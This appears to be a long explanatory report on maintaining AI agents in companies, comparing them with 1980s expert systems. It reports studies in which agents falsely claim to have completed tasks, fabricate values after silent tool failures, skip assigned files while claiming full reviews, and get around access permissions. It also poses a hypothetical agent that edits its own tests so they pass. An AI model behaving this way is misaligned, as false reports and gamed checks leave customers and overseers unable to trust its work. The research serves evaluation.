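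AI may also be speeding up its own development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on the company's internal data. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's central estimate is that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how METR reached its conclusions. Mowshowitz takes the report to mean that AI could take over its own improvement in less than a year if the trend simply continues.

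### Replies from each side

Narayanan and Kapoor's supporters can answer that METR's tasks are unusually tidy. METR acknowledges that the tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, and that most jobs are messier. It compares a model's horizon to what a new employee or a freelancer could do without a colleague's knowledge of the company. That limitation is serious for upkeep, because upkeep depends on knowing why somebody wrote an instruction.

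Models also do worse when the work calls for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of press coverage, reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and its staff judged none of the designs useful. But models are improving here too, with newer ones "borderline above the bar" on these tasks and those from a year earlier clearly below it.

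In real work, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, according to Udinmwen. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared such company data with extrapolations from METR's data. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolations predicted that agents could complete tasks 33 times as long as OpenAI's agents managed in real work and 41 times as long as Google's did. Naam estimated the METR figures from a general index of capability, and he lists several objections to his method, including that some of the real tasks may have been impossible.

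The size of the gap matters less than whether it is growing. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or a delay of 18 months at 3.6 months per doubling. If real work followed the same trend, agents' horizon on messy tasks would reach METR's current figures by the middle of 2028. Naam thinks the gap is widening, because OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied, but four months is a short period for judging a trend.

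Reliability raises a similar problem. A company would not let an agent pay refunds if it got half of them wrong. If β is 1, a model with a 27-hour horizon succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of just under seven hours, but 99% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes. METR does not report a 99% horizon because it would need many more very short tasks to measure one. It expects the horizon at high reliability to grow at a similar rate. If so, the 99% horizon would grow from 16 minutes to an hour in about seven months.

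Failures also cluster on particular tasks. METR found that GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model, always succeeded at about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying would not help with the tasks it always failed.

People who expect rapid change can reasonably reply that agents could take over the upkeep too. An agent might record the reason for each instruction, run the regression tests and brief a new manager, so that losing staff would matter much less. In *AI is not a normal technology*, the pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026) argues that the whole dispute depends on whether AI will eventually be able to do everything people can, including managing other AIs. If a model lacks a skill, a company can pay people to record themselves using it and train the next model on the recordings.

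Narayanan answers that delegating tasks is different from automating a whole process. If people understand a piece of work well enough to specify it, they can hand it to AI. That leaves the work between the tasks, which is essential but hard to formalise. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September post about the company's own research, partly supports him. It says that agents are handling increasingly complex work but that bottlenecks will probably keep overall progress below what the individual measures suggest. People at OpenAI still choose the priorities and decide which results to pursue.

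The slow-adoption side has the better argument on upkeep for now. An agent can run a regression test, but somebody has to decide what the correct answer is after a policy changes, and with expert systems the people responsible for such decisions had often left or had no time. Rapid progress could also increase the work. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and a company that switches to each new model has to check its set-up each time. The argument would be much weaker if companies could trust agents to decide what the correct answer is, but a longer time horizon on software tasks is only indirect evidence that they can.

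### One boom is a small sample

Even a careful comparison of causes relies heavily on one class of systems. Expert systems shared a decade, a few programming languages and a small group of suppliers. If most of them failed, any of these shared features might have contributed, and we cannot learn from the survivors what would have happened without those features.

Studying more expert systems would help only a little. By a simple statistical formula, n systems whose outcomes have an average correlation of ρ provide about as much information about the general rate as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a hypothetical correlation of 0.2, 100 systems provide as much information as fewer than five independent ones, and even a million could not exceed the limit of 1/ρ, which is five. Any substantial correlation limits the information in the same way.

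The forecast also depends on which technology agents are compared with. Expert systems are an obvious choice because people called them artificial intelligence, but agents also resemble ordinary business software, and Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet. A forecast based on relational databases, whose market became enormous, would be much more optimistic.

A cause of trouble in expert systems is more likely to affect agents if it also damaged other kinds of software. Changes in the world and in connected software affected XCON's hand-written rules, hospital alerts in the 2010s and the statistical models that Vela and colleagues tested, which had no rules. Losing the person who understood a system caused trouble for other hospital software as well as for expert systems. The evidence that experts' knowledge is hard to extract is much narrower, because few other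 kinds of software required extracting it. Predictions about drift and lost staff therefore deserve more confidence than predictions about knowledge acquisition. There is almost no data from the 1980s on models that a supplier can change or on agents that act with nobody in between, so that evidence has to come from agents already at work.

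## What does it take to keep agents running in companies?

Evidence on agents at work is still thin, but one study looked closely at how companies build and run them. Between April and November 2025, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 people who build agents (*Measuring Agents in Production*, 2025). They focused on the interviews and on 86 survey responses about agents that had users, in full production or in a pilot.

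Most of these agents had little freedom. In the survey, 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person stepped in, and 47% for fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 teams had also fixed the order of the work in advance. One agent, which helps clinicians get insurers' approval for treatment, always looks up the patient's cover, then checks whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. It decides only how to carry out each stage.

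Some teams let their agents read data but not change it. For example, one agent investigated software faults and proposed a plan, which engineers then carried out. About half of the agents served the company's own employees. Mistakes did less harm in internal use, and someone was available to correct them.

People also did most of the checking. Experts, operators or users checked the output of 74% of the agents. Another language model judged the output of 52%, and many teams used both methods. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no set of test tasks with known answers. They compared versions by testing them on live users or waited for feedback. For the insurance agent, that feedback might be a delayed approval or a financial loss.

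Some of these percentages are based on few answers, 60 for the number of steps and 31 for methods of checking. Pan and colleagues found many participants through their own professional networks, and they looked for agents that had reached users. The study is therefore a better guide to how working agents are built than to how many keep working.

People still seem to supervise most of what agents do, though less closely than before in programming. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined about a million actions that agents took through its customers' software, nearly half of them in software engineering. Anthropic's model Claude classified 73% of the actions as involving a person in some way and only 0.8% as irreversible. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per programming session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December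 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled.

Other companies were more cautious. In *Why change your IT operating model now for agentic AI?*, a survey by the consultancy Oliver Wyman, 70% of chief information officers required human approval at each step. For *Agentic AI in Industry*, Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners at 12 companies about software engineering. Seven of the companies used AI in production only as an assistant, four gave agents limited tasks such as reviewing code, and one had several agents working together.

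### How many agents last?

Gill followed particular expert systems over five years. The best-known figures on agents come from forecasts and from surveys of companies about their projects, so they don't show what happens to particular agents over time.

The research firm Gartner predicted in 2025 that companies would cancel over 40% of agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear business value or inadequate risk controls. The figure is a judgement rather than a count of cancelled projects. According to Outsourcing Today's *Gartner predicts over 40% of Agentic AI projects will be canceled*, Gartner cited a January 2025 webinar poll of 3,412 people, who could not have known what their companies would cancel over the next three years. Gartner's analyst Anushree Verma described most of the projects as early experiments, so the forecast covers many that never reached routine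 use. Its deadline is still a year away.

#### The 95% figure

Project NANDA, at the MIT Media Lab, reported in July 2025 that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI. Virtualization Review's *MIT Report Finds Most AI Business Investments Fail, Reveals 'GenAI Divide'* (2025) also quotes a second version, in which 5% of "integrated AI pilots" were extracting millions in value and most of the rest had no measurable effect on profit. In a third version, only 5% of custom company tools reached production. The success rate is unlikely to be 5% for organisations, pilots and tools alike.

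Another result in the report is hard to reconcile with the third version. BigDATAwire notes that about 33% of the tools companies built themselves reached deployment, compared with about 67% of those they developed with outside partners. BigDATAwire also objected that NANDA barely explained how it had calculated the 95% and counted a pilot as a failure unless it produced a lasting rise in profits.

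Tim Sanders, another critic, pointed to the small sample of 52 interviews and 150 survey responses, which NANDA collected at four conferences. Futuriom's *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025) quotes Kevin Werbach, who wanted NANDA to release its full data or retract the report. Futuriom also asks whether the 5% of organisations that reached production should be compared with the 20% that ran a pilot, which would mean that a quarter of those that tried succeeded.

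The blogger msukhareva judged the report's method sound but seriously limited, and argued that NANDA had framed the report to promote the technical standards it is developing for agents. The World Economic Forum accepts that the percentage is contested but finds the general direction convincing. In its own interviews with finance leaders, success depended far more on the system around the model than on how powerful the model was.

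Even if the 95% figure were right, it would not measure how many agents stay in use. An agent can run for years without a measurable effect on profit, and a company can drop a profitable one when its priorities change.

#### What other surveys counted

Other surveys give figures from 18% to 74%. CIO Dive reports on a 2025 S&P Global survey of more than 1,000 respondents in North America and Europe. Three news reports from 2026 each describe another survey: *AI Rollback*, on research by the vendor CambrianEdge.ai; Hale's *Enterprises need to connect AI to the right data*; and Sellers's *AI Agent Statistics*. The highest figure, 74%, comes from *Production is where the real story starts* (2026) by Sinch, a company that sells customer messaging services.

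| Source | What the survey counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Rollback | Organisations that had abandoned or rolled back AI initiatives | 18% |
| CIO Dive | Companies abandoning most of their AI initiatives | 42%, up from 17% a year earlier |
| CIO Dive | Trial projects that the average organisation scrapped before production | 46% |
| Hale | Firms that had abandoned AI projects over unclear goals | Over half |
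| Sellers | People who said fewer than half of their department's agents reach long-term production | 71% |
| Sinch | Companies with a live customer agent that had ever rolled one back or shut one down | 74% |

Sinch's figure looks closest to Gill's finding that about two-thirds of expert systems fell into disuse or were abandoned, because it is the only one limited to companies already using agents. But Sinch asked whether a company had *ever* rolled back or shut down an agent because of a governance failure, such as a leak of personal data. A company that shut down its refund agent and restarted a corrected version the next day would answer yes.

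Sinch also counted companies, while Gill counted systems. If each agent has a 10% chance of a rollback and a company has 13 agents, the company's chance of at least one rollback is 1 − 0.9¹³, or about 75%. With five agents per company, 74% would imply a chance of about 24% for each agent. Without the number of agents, we can't calculate a rollback rate per agent from the survey, let alone a half-life.

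The breakdown of answers may also come from a small group. Its six percentages exactly match what 101 respondents would produce if 75 of them had answered yes. Companies that described their safeguards as fully mature reported a higher rate of rollbacks, 81%. Sinch attributes this to better monitoring, and a company that never looks for problems would report few rollbacks.

#### Projects that companies dropped or kept

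In *Agentic AI early adopters have failed, pivoted, and learned these 3 lessons* (Lazzaro, 2026), four companies that had scored highly in *Fortune*'s ranking of AI use describe what happened to their own agents. Salesforce went from hundreds of internal agents to a few that it expected to bring specific benefits. "We chased too much all at once," said Andy White, the executive responsible. A survey like Gill's would probably record most of the original agents as abandoned, although Salesforce still uses agents in every department.

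The mining company Freeport-McMoRan chose narrower uses for agents from the start. Its best results came from sales invoices, which are complicated because the price depends on the by-products in each load of material. In six months, which is still a short trial, agents processed about $500 million of invoices for one product line, and the company plans to extend them to others. It sets targets for each agent to avoid overestimating the agents' success.

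Gill's survey would be difficult to repeat for agents because companies do not always count them. The technology company Kyndryl stopped counting its agents after the first year because it learned little from the number, and neither its chief information officer nor White knew how many of their companies' workflows used agents.

The reasons companies give for dropping AI projects partly match those Gill found for expert systems. Unclear goals and a lack of focus are organisational problems, like the changes of priority that ended several expert systems. But companies in the S&P survey named cost as one of the main obstacles, whereas Gill found that economic failure did not explain expert systems' short lives. Many of the AI projects never reached production, so the difference may partly come from comparing trials with finished systems.

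### Instructions, tools and documents

Each part of an agent set-up can go out of date separately. Instructions are the easiest to change and tend to grow. In Pan and colleagues' survey, about half of the agents had instructions of under 500 tokens (roughly 375 English words), while an eighth had more than 10,000 (roughly 7,500 words). Interviewed teams said that long instructions often built up as they added safeguards, exceptions and company policies. R1's rule base grew in much the same way, as each mistake led to a correction.

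The lengths don't show how often teams edit their instructions, so they can't be compared with XCON's yearly rate of change. They suggest, though, that some agents will develop the kind of conflicts that made XCON hard to maintain. Suppose the refund agent has the instructions "refund damaged goods at once" and "never refund gift cards by phone", and a customer phones about a gift card that arrived with an unreadable code. XCON's inference engine would have settled such a conflict by a fixed strategy, but a language model has to work out which instruction matters more, and its answer may change from one day to the next.

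Gualtieri, interviewed in IT Brew's *AI agents are making vendor switching messier*, recommends keeping an agent's instructions simple and precise, even if that means splitting it into several agents. Digital divided XCON's rules into modules for a similar reason. The article also notes that anyone in a company can now afford to start an agent, which the company then has to maintain.

Tool descriptions go out of date when somebody changes the software behind them. One team that Pan and colleagues interviewed had put a layer of software between the agent and the company's live systems. If a field's name changes in the database, the team can translate the new name in this layer so that the agent still gets the old one. The team still has to find out about the change, and it also has to maintain the layer. Permissions need similar attention. Another team gave its agent the same access rights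 as the employee using it, but found that the agent could get around them when a tool and a document had conflicting permissions.

Reference documents can take more work than either. A company in Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues' study used its own programming languages, which models had rarely seen in training, so it built a searchable database of internal documents for its code-reviewing agents. The agents reportedly cut the time to fix a bug from days or weeks to hours, but keeping the database current as the code changed took substantial maintenance.

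### Memory

An agent may need to remember a customer's earlier messages, a note from an employee, or its progress on a task. Companies often run agents in containers, which are packages of software that a platform can stop, delete and replace at any time. Unless the developers store this information elsewhere, it is lost when the container is deleted.

In *Built to Remember, Shipped to Forget*, Mastouri, Ksontini and Barrak (2026) examined 433 agent systems with public code. Of the 265 that needed to remember something between requests, 37% would lose it if the program restarted and 42% if the platform replaced the container. To check such predictions, they caused restarts and similar events on 12 systems, and 14 of the 16 predicted failures happened.

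Two pieces of software can each behave as their manuals describe and still cause a failure together. The production server for LangGraph, a popular toolkit for building agents, allows up to 180 seconds for unfinished work when it shuts down. Docker, a common container platform, waits ten seconds by default before forcibly stopping a program. Docker will therefore cut off a refund that needs another minute. If the agent later resumes from its last saved step, it may pay the refund again, unless the payment system detects the repeated request.

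All 433 systems used LangGraph, and a company with experienced operations staff might do better. But the problem is easy to overlook, because an agent's memory can work correctly throughout a demonstration and then be lost at the first software update.

Notes that survive also need upkeep, like the note about a courier the shop no longer uses. If an agent loses all its memory, someone may complain, but an agent with an outdated note can keep applying it unnoticed.

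### Tests

The usual regression test for an agent is a set of questions with ideal answers, often called a golden set. According to Forrester's *Please Test Your AI Agents Like At All*, companies often run it only after a notable change, such as a new model or several new uses. The people who run the tests might not consider a change to the returns policy notable.

Building the set can be slow. Two teams in Pan and colleagues' study, one of them in insurance, spent months collecting and labelling cases because no public data existed. Other teams built theirs from old support tickets and logs, and added new cases as experts reviewed them. But *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) cites earlier research, based on 26 interviews and 332 survey responses, which found that many teams could run only "basic health checks" on models whose answers vary.

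The set then needs maintenance of its own, as Menzies warned for expert systems.

### When the supplier retires the model

A company that rents a model has to replace it on the supplier's schedule. After Anthropic retires a model, requests to it fail. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models and advises customers to test replacements well before the retirement date. OpenAI also notifies affected customers by email.

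The version of GPT-5 dated 7 August 2025 and a version of the older o3 both retire in December 2026, according to the technical firm Private DevOps (2026). The GPT-5 version will have lasted about 16 months. If later models last as long, the owner of an agent used for five years, the period of Gill's survey, will have to change its model at least three times, even if the owner is happy with the existing one.

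The change can also reach companies that never dealt with the supplier. Make, a service for connecting business software, warned customers in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that any workflow using Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4 would fail after that date. Suppliers also retire other products. On 3 June 2026, OpenAI announced in *Deprecations* that Agent Builder, a tool for building agents, would shut down on 30 November. Its users had to move their agents to a different OpenAI product.

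Preparing early does not always help. In June, OpenAI told users of an older image model to replace it with GPT-Image-2 by 1 December. It later changed the recommended replacement to two versions of GPT-Image-2.6. endoflife.date's *OpenAI API models* dates their release to 4 November, less than four weeks before the deadline. A customer who had tested and adopted GPT-Image-2 over the summer no longer had the recommended model. endoflife.date also lists GPT-6.1 Sol as released on 29 September and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November, seven weeks later.

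Pan and colleagues found that switching an agent to a newer model can break its workflow, because the instructions, tests and surrounding software have been fitted to the old model's behavior. Some teams therefore ran old models alongside new ones, which works only until the supplier retires the old ones. Teams were also reluctant to train a model further on their own data, because they would have to repeat the training for each new version.

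These interviews show that new models break agents, but they don't measure how often. Even a low rate could cause trouble. If an agent handles 50 kinds of case, and a new model has an independent 2% chance of getting each kind wrong, the chance of at least one new problem is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. Some of these problems will produce no error message.

Companies can reduce their dependence on the supplier's schedule by hosting their own models. One company in Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues' study did this, partly to control which version it used, but its models were less capable than the large rented ones. It needed old versions to reproduce earlier results, so when it used an outside supplier, it had to settle continued access in the contract. *Rein in AI agents and retest when models change, IT leaders warn* (Murphy, 2026) collects seven IT leaders' views on the challenges of 2027,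 which include changing models.

### When a policy and a database change in the same month

The parts of a set-up also depend on one another. Suppose the online shop shortens its returns period from 30 days after delivery to 14 for orders from 1 March onwards. On 15 March, it also moves to a new order database. The agent's lookup tool used to return only the delivery date. In the new database, that field holds the dispatch date, and the delivery date is in a new field.

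Dana and Eric both order on 16 March, and both parcels leave the next day. Dana's arrives on 22 March, and she asks for a refund on 3 April, 12 days after delivery. Eric's arrives on 18 March, and he asks for a refund on 7 April, 20 days after delivery. Dana should get a refund, but Eric should not.

| What the shop has updated | Dana | Eric |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Refund (right) | Refund (wrong) |
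| The returns period only | Refusal (wrong) | Refusal (right) |
| The tool description only | Refund (right) | Refund (wrong) |
| Both | Refund (right) | Refusal (right) |

Updating only the returns period corrects Eric's case but breaks Dana's, because the agent counts 17 days from dispatch. It was already counting from the wrong date, but under the 30-day rule this seldom changed the answer. A maintainer who saw a wrong refusal just after editing the instructions would naturally suspect the new wording, even though that wording is correct.

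The remaining parts need changes too:

- **Tool:** It must now return the date of the order as well, because the agent needs it to decide which returns period applies.
- **Instructions:** The 30-day rule has to stay for a while. If an order from 28 February arrives on 10 March, the customer can return it until 9 April. Somebody then has to remember to delete the rule.
- **Reference documents:** The shop must replace the old policy, along with any help page that repeats it. Otherwise the agent may find both versions.
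- **Memory:** An employee may once have told the agent that customers always have 30 days.
- **Tests:** A stored case in which a customer gets a refund on day 20 has to become two cases, one for each policy. If the tests use recorded replies from the old database, they will keep passing while the live agent reads the wrong date. Somebody has to record new replies.

One person who knew about all of this might finish in an afternoon. But the policy probably came from sales and the database from IT, and perhaps neither department knew that the agent relied on them. Only 10% of the chief information officers in Oliver Wyman's survey could, on request, describe the core governance information for every agent in production. A company that doesn't know who is responsible for an agent will have trouble telling that person about a new database.

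### Can agents do the upkeep themselves?

An agent could do much of that afternoon's work. It could search every document and note for "30 days", read the new database's manual, rewrite the tool description and run the tests. XCON's maintainers needed about a year to learn their job, whereas a model can read a long set of instructions in seconds and doesn't have to learn the language first. When a supplier retires a model, an agent could run the whole golden set on several replacements overnight.

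Some companies already let agents do related work. One team that Pan and colleagues studied used an agent to convert old code. The agent made and tested each change in a copy of the live system, and the change went into use only after software checks. Anthropic found agents deploying bug fixes to live web applications. Nearly half of the teams in Pan and colleagues' survey drafted instructions with help from a language model.

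Only 9% of teams used a prompt optimiser to revise the instructions automatically. This program tries different wordings and keeps whichever scores best on a set of test cases. It needs test cases with correct answers, and most of the interviewed teams had none. If a policy changed, it would also keep favouring wordings that fit the old one until somebody corrected the cases.

Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues used a scale of AI use whose highest level is agents that monitor, repair and rebuild software by themselves. None of the 12 companies in their interview study had reached that level, even in an experiment. Models have improved quickly since most of the interviews, so this result is better evidence of what companies were ready to allow than of what agents can do.

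#### Who checks the repair?

Companies disagree about whether a person has to check an agent's changes. In VentureBeat's August 2026 survey, 56% of respondents at organisations with autonomous agents already let some changes to live systems go ahead on automated tests alone, or planned to within a year. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports that the figure was 75% in July. Such a large fall in one month may partly reflect differences in who answered.

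Automated tests work best when they are independent of the repair. Suppose an agent misreads the new policy and counts the 14 days from the date of the order. If it edits both the instructions and the stored answers to match that misreading, every test passes. If the agent misreads one policy in 20, and a separate check catches 90% of such mistakes, one change in 200 goes wrong unnoticed. If the check is always based on the same misreading, one change in 20 still goes wrong unnoticed. Using a different model as the checker would help only to the extent that it made different mistakes.

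Developers' repairs are not always complete either. Mastouri and colleagues found 122 cases in which developers had tried to fix a problem with restarts, lost memory or something similar. Only about two-thirds of the fixes fully solved the problem.

Human review is more independent, but it takes time. Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues found that every company in their study that gave agents limited tasks required a person to verify the results, and one subject to safety regulations required two people to review code. They call this review both the trusted gate and a bottleneck. If a company has 200 agents, each needs one change a week and each review takes 20 minutes, people spend about 67 hours a week reviewing, however quickly the agents write the changes. In the CambrianEdge.ai research, 62% of companies had no defined process for reviewing AI-generated work.

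A company can save some of this time by separating the changes that software can check from those that need a decision. A program can compare the agent's delivery dates with the courier's records and find the wrong field. No record shows whether a customer who ordered in February should keep the 30 days, so somebody in the sales department has to decide, and the company has to tell the agent whom to ask.

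## Do agents fail unnoticed when their surroundings change?

After the online shop changed its order database, its agent kept answering customers, and some of the answers were wrong. An expert system would probably have failed by not acting. Suppose the shop had a rule that pays a refund if the date in the "delivered" field is less than 30 days ago. If the new database has no such field, the rule never fires and no refunds go out, much as hospital alerts stopped when somebody changed a drug's code.

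An agent in this position reads whatever the database returns and uses the closest match. If the field is now called "received", the agent will probably take it for the delivery date and be right, so a change that would have stopped the rule does no harm. If the only date left is "dispatched", the agent may use that instead and count from the wrong day. The customer gets a fluent reply either way, and nobody can tell from the reply whether the agent used the right date.

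Agents should therefore keep working through many changes that would have stopped an expert system, but the failures that remain are harder to notice. When an expert system's refund rule stops firing, refunds fall to zero and somebody in accounts may ask why, but the number of refunds may look almost normal when an agent counts from the wrong day.

### Does the software report an error?

An agent is much more likely to handle a problem well if the software it calls reports an error. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, asked a model for facts such as the balance of a particular account. They forced it to call a tool for each answer and made every tool return something unusable. They counted an answer as dishonest if the model made up a value, passed on the unusable one as if it were real, or gave a false reason for not answering. When the tool reported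 an error, such as a timeout, the model never answered dishonestly under their standard instructions. When the tool reported success, 45% of answers were dishonest if the value had been blanked out, and 19% if the data had expired.

Most of these results come from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small model from 2025, so the percentages may not apply to current models. The difference between reported and unreported errors probably applies more widely. *Accepted but Wrong* (2026) cites another experiment, by Kraishan, in which agents flagged plausible wrong values far less often than explicit errors.

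Real services often fail without reporting an error. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) sent slightly altered requests to commercial data services from 27 vendors. In one service that finds people by job title, a search for "vp" at companies of a certain size returned 28,417 people, while the same search for "vice_president" returned no people and no error. When they wrote the company size as "51-200" instead of "51,200", the service ignored it and returned 160,884 people, the same number as when they left the size out.

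Whether the altered request failed silently depended on how the vendor had specified the permitted values. The request produced an error in all 111 cases where the specification listed the values in a form that software could check, but failed silently in 44 of the 61 where it only described them in a sentence. Li and colleagues then gave ordinary search tasks to 12 models. In 94 runs, the agent got an empty result. It tried a different value in only 11 of these runs and never found one that worked. In 41% of the runs it told the user that no such people existed, and in 12% it made up a figure.

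Li and colleagues work for the company whose platform they used to reach the vendors. They tested services that were badly specified from the start, not services that had changed. But a vendor that renamed "vp" without publishing a list of permitted values would create the same problem for an agent that had worked correctly for months.

### False reports of completion

Agents also report success on tasks they have failed when nothing around them has changed. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations by models from eight families, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. A program compared the final state of the database with what the task required. The agents failed 1,730 times. In 45% of the failures on airline tasks and 47% of those on retail tasks, the agent claimed in its last message that it had done the job, for example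 by telling a customer that a refund was on its way when the database contained no refund.

The figure was only 3% for telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could also check whether the agent's actions had worked. These checks may have exposed failures before the conversation ended, but this explanation is uncertain because the telecom tasks differed in other ways too.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on review jobs, such as a security audit of a billing program. The files were short enough for each model to read in full. In 68% of 1,140 runs, the agent did not open every file it was assigned, even though reading a single distinctive line counted as opening a file. In four-fifths of these incomplete runs, or more than half of all runs, the final report was misleading because it either claimed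 a complete review or failed to mention the gap.

The models included Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest available earlier in 2026. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that opened every file. A manager who uses an agent's own reports to detect drift would therefore be relying on a source that was unreliable even before any drift occurred.

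### Changed tools

The tools that agents use change often. Many agents get their tools from servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to other software. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) traced the published versions of 515 such servers. By the latest version, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and withdrawn another 22.1%.

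Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) report the clearest experiment on how agents cope with such changes in *Experience Rot*. They built a calendar, a task list and a mail program, each in two versions that differed in one detail. For example, the agent has to list the people at a meeting under "attendees" in one version of the calendar and under "guests" in the other. If the agent uses the wrong word, the calendar accepts the request but stores a meeting with nobody in it.

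Two groups of agents first did a task successfully on one version. One group then did a similar task on the same version, while the other did it on the other version without being told of the change. A third group did only the second task. All the agents could look up the current documentation at any time. In some tests the documentation was complete, while in others it gave only a value's range (such as a priority from 1 to 4) and not what the numbers meant.

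| Agent's earlier experience | Success with incomplete documentation | Success with complete documentation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 88–100% |
| Current version | 100% | 100% |
| Old version | 23% | 26–49% |

New agents mostly coped with any version of the tool if the documentation was complete. Agents with outdated experience usually repeated their old request, and did so 69% of the time even when the tool description showed the change. One model noticed that a field had disappeared from the description but kept using it, reasoning, "The tool accepted duration_minutes before. I'll do the same." In 347 of the 348 failed runs with complete documentation, the agent reported that it had done the task.

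An experienced agent thus loses some of the flexibility that distinguishes it from a rule base. Agents succeeded 46% of the time after one earlier task on the old version, 33% after three, and 26% after ten. If this decline continues beyond ten tasks, an agent that has run for months could be more likely to fail after a silent change than a new one.

Telling the agents that the service had been updated raised success only from 46% to 50%. Checking the result worked much better. In 97 runs, the agent made the old request and then read back what the service had stored, and in 94 of these it noticed and corrected the mistake. When Xu and colleagues instructed agents to read back the stored result every time, success rose to 91% with complete documentation and 69% with incomplete documentation, but this took more than twice the usual number of calls to the model.

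These were small artificial services, and the six models did not include the best from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Qwen3.8-Flash read back every change it made and nearly always recovered, while three other models never did so when the documentation was complete. Two agents that perform equally well before a change could therefore give a company very different results after it.

Liu and colleagues tested stronger models on 123 real MCP servers. They had another model revise the servers' tools over five rounds, much as a developer might, while keeping the original functions. A model then graded each agent's work out of ten. GPT-5.4 fell from 7.23 to 6.24 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 7.22 to 6.18, but Claude Opus 4.6 fell only from 7.15 to 6.77. The three had scored almost the same on the original tools, so testing them before the change would not have shown whose score would fall least.

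The agents in this study had no memory of the old tools, so their lower scores suggest that the revised tools were harder to use, not that the agents kept using them the old way. Adding tools and rewriting descriptions did the most harm, while removing tools did little. *AgentPerturb* (2026) also found that replacing a description was the most damaging change for one model, Hunyuan-3-High, but in that study adding a tool lowered performance by only about five percentage points. In both studies, changing a few words in a description, which a developer might not even consider a change to the software, can do more harm than removing a tool.

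### Outdated documents and memory

An agent gets no error message when a document it relies on goes out of date. To notice, it needs newer information and must give that information priority over the document.

Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, tested this with 400 fictional histories of conversations with a personal assistant. In one of the simpler histories, a user says they live in Seattle and later mentions setting up utilities for a new flat in Portland, but never says they have moved. Chao and colleagues asked each model directly whether the old fact was still true, made a request that depended on the new fact, and made a request that wrongly assumed the old one.

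The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 55% right overall. In the simpler histories, it identified 92% of the outdated facts when asked directly, but took the change into account in only 71% of ordinary requests. When the user's request assumed the old fact, it objected only 30% of the time. This is worrying for customer service. A customer who writes "I'm still within my 30 days, so please refund me" assumes the old policy, and an agent that has the new policy may still apply the old one.

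*When Does Memory Help?* (2026) found a similar gap between having information and using it. In 55 of its harder test cases, the agent retrieved the latest value from memory, but it acted on that value in only 30 of them.

An agent can also find outdated notes by checking their sources, if it chooses the right notes to check. Nakayashiki (2026), in *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, gave agents six short notes about a business whose results were declining. One note warned against repeating a discount because it had driven customers away. A newer record had withdrawn this warning, but nobody had updated the note. Before deciding what to do, each agent could look up the records behind two of the notes.

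The agents checked the outdated warning only 20% of the time, apparently because it seemed settled, whereas choosing two notes at random would have reached it a third of the time. In 77% of the cases where the warning had been withdrawn, their decision followed the old note. The six models included Claude Opus 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6. When Nakayashiki used one of the two checks to show the agents the relevant record, they followed the current record in 145 of 150 cases. The models could use the new information, but they rarely looked for it. With four checks instead of two, they looked up the warning 89% of the time, so the tight limit was part of the problem.

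Dates can help an agent choose between two documents, but they can also mislead it. Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Memory Trust Gap*, gave small models an outdated note together with a current record. The largest model, with 8 billion parameters, always ignored a plain outdated note. But when the researchers made the note look as convincing as possible, partly by dating it later than the record, the model followed it every time. Making the date just one day later was enough to produce most of the effect of recency. These models are far smaller than those most companies use for agents. Still, a company could create the same situation by accident if it copied old policy files to a new system that dated them by when they were copied.

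### A changed mix of cases

All these experiments change the tools or the information but keep the tasks the same. We can estimate the effect of a changed mix of cases from an agent's results on different kinds of task.

In Advani's data, agents failed on 22% of airline tasks and 11% of telecom tasks. They falsely claimed success on about 10% of all airline tasks but only 0.4% of telecom tasks. If a company's agent had the same rates, and the share of airline tasks rose from 10% to 50% with telecom making up the rest, its failure rate would rise from about 12% to 16.5% of tasks, and false claims of success would rise from about 1.4% to 5.2%.

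| Share of airline tasks | All failures | Failures reported as successes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.0% | 1.3% |
| 50% | 16.4% | 5.1% |

Total failures would rise by about a third, while failures that the agent reported as successes would almost quadruple. To a company that believed these false reports, the failure rate would appear to rise only from 10.7% to 11.3%, and the company might think little had changed.

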